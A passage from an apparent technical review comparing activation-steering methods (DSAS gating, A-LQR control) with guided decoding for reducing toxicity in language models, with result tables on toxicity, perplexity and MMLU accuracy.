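Steering an instruction-tuned model's sentiment or topic should at least work better than asking the model for that sentiment or topic. GCAV barely beat such a request for sentiment on Llama 2 Chat. Base models are different because they often fail to follow instructions.

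### Steering only where the text needs it

Some of the damage to fluency comes from steering text that needs no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, address this with DSAS, a gate that can be added to existing steering methods. At each steered layer, a small classifier gives every token a value g between 0 and 1, depending on how much its activation resembles those of toxic text. The program then mixes the original activation h with the steered one, T(h):

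new activation = (1 − g) · h + g · T(h)

For a method that adds a vector c · v, this simplifies to h + g · c · v. With c = 2, a harmless token with g = 0.05 moves by 0.1 · v, while a toxic one with g = 0.9 moves by 1.8 · v. A user can therefore increase c without disturbing harmless text as much.

Training the gate takes only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The program averages the activations over each sentence and fits a logistic regression at every layer. It uses averages because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic.

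Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on TET prompts with CAA, ITI and LinEAS, a method that learns its shifts for all layers together. They ran each method at many strengths. For the table, they chose the setting with the least toxicity that kept perplexity within 5%, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU within 3%, of the original model's:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
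|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

The gate reduced toxicity further in all nine comparisons. Every method had the same limits on quality, so the comparison is better matched than most in this literature. But the steered model's perplexity was measured on 20,000 ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so it shows that steering mostly preserves predictions on unrelated text, not that the detoxified continuations are fluent.

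In one example, a model steered away from bananas was given an unrelated prompt, the beginning of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With plain CAA, the model drifted into a passage about programming, but with DSAS at twice the steering strength, it continued the fairy tale.

DSAS makes steering more like guided decoding because a classifier evaluates every token during generation. This adds little computation, about two operations for each number in the activation, but the result depends on the classifier. If the classifier can't separate toxic from harmless text and gives everything a value near 0.5, DSAS becomes ordinary steering at half strength.

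### Steering towards a target at every layer

A vector added at one layer passes through all the later ones, which may amplify or weaken it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, take this into account with a standard technique from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator. Their method, A-LQR, measures how far the activation h extends along a steering direction v of length 1, compares this with a target β, and adds

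(β − v · h) · K · v

If the matrix K left v unchanged, this would be the smallest shift that reaches the target exactly, as in GCAV. A-LQR instead calculates K from the model's layers. This K accounts for how a shift at one layer will affect the next ones, and it balances the distance from the target against the size of the shifts.

Recalculating K for every text would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues calculate it once per layer. This is accurate only if a layer responds to small changes in roughly the same way whatever the text. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity of these responses across unrelated prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where simple steering vectors often work best.

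They tested A-LQR on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, repeated five times. The cells show the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged toxic, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | No control | Activation addition | ITI | Linear AcT | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 1.10 (11.4) | 0.96 (10.2) | 0.92 (8.8) | 0.18 (12.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.56 (12.6) | 0.64 (9.4) | 1.04 (7.5) | 0.12 (8.4) |
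| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 0.16 (10.8) | 0.96 (8.8) | 0.78 (8.9) | 0.12 (9.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72 (8.6) | – | 1.62 (–) | 3.14 (8.4) | 0.22 (8.8) |

A-LQR has the lowest toxicity on all four models, 17 to 43 times lower than without control. These ratios are imprecise, because a toxicity rate of 0.12% is only about one toxic text per thousand. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the difference between A-LQR and activation addition is too small to be meaningful.

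A-LQR raised perplexity by 3% and 9% on the Qwen models, 24% on Llama 3 8B and 37% on Gemma 2 2B. Skifstad and colleagues call these increases minimal, which is true only of the Qwen models. Mean-AcT, a simpler method in the same test, lowered Gemma's toxicity to 0.50% without increasing perplexity. A-LQR barely changed the variety of two-token phrases, so the higher perplexity on Gemma probably doesn't come from crude repetition.

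A-LQR and activation addition differ most clearly in their effect on general knowledge. Activation addition lowered MMLU accuracy by about 18 points on each of the three models where Skifstad and colleagues tried it, for example from 79% to 61% on Qwen 2.5 14B. With A-LQR, accuracy stayed within about one point of the original. Activation addition's low toxicity on Qwen 2.5 14B therefore came with a large loss of general knowledge, which toxicity and perplexity scores would not fully show.

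These two studies show that the fluency problems of simple steering vectors are partly avoidable. Both compared their methods only with other forms of steering, so they do not show that steering has caught up with guided decoding.

### Few newer models have been used to test both families

In their rerun on LLaMA-3-8B, Turner and colleagues compared guided decoding with activation addition, but not with a stronger steering method. For instruction-tuned models, the main evidence is still Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model. None of the 2026 studies above tests both a hidden-layer steering vector and a guided decoding method on a model newer than GPT-2.

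Saglam and Kalogerias provide the closest available comparison, between TIDE and RAD. On Llama 3.1-8B, with both methods at a perplexity of 5.2, TIDE produced toxic text for 6% of challenging prompts and RAD at β = 75 for 10%. Because TIDE tunes each prompt against the scoring classifier, this result is weak evidence about steering vectors calculated in advance.

Combining separate studies does not solve the problem. Gemma 2 2B appears in three of them, each with a different test:

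| Method | Prompts | What counts as toxic | Without control | With control | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, β = 100 | Challenging | At least one of 3 continuations, Perspective API | 58.8% | 6.9% | +78%, generated text |
| CAA with DSAS | TET | Each continuation, RoBERTa classifier | 18.5% | 3.5% | None, Wikipedia text |
| A-LQR | Random | Each continuation, RoBERTa classifier | 4.2% | 0.2% | +37%, generated text |

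A-LQR has the largest relative reduction, but it was also tested on the easiest prompts. DSAS leaves perplexity unchanged, but this was measured on Wikipedia text rather than the model's own output. RAD has the largest increase in perplexity, but at a temperature of 0.1, where uncontrolled text is already very predictable.

It is also unclear whether instruction tuning makes guided decoding less effective. Guided decoding changes the logits directly, so later layers cannot weaken its effect as they can with a steering vector. But if an instruction-tuned model assigns one token a very high probability, a small change to the logits will rarely alter the choice. A useful test would compare RAD, CAA with DSAS, and a well-written prompt on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, at several strengths and at low and high temperatures.
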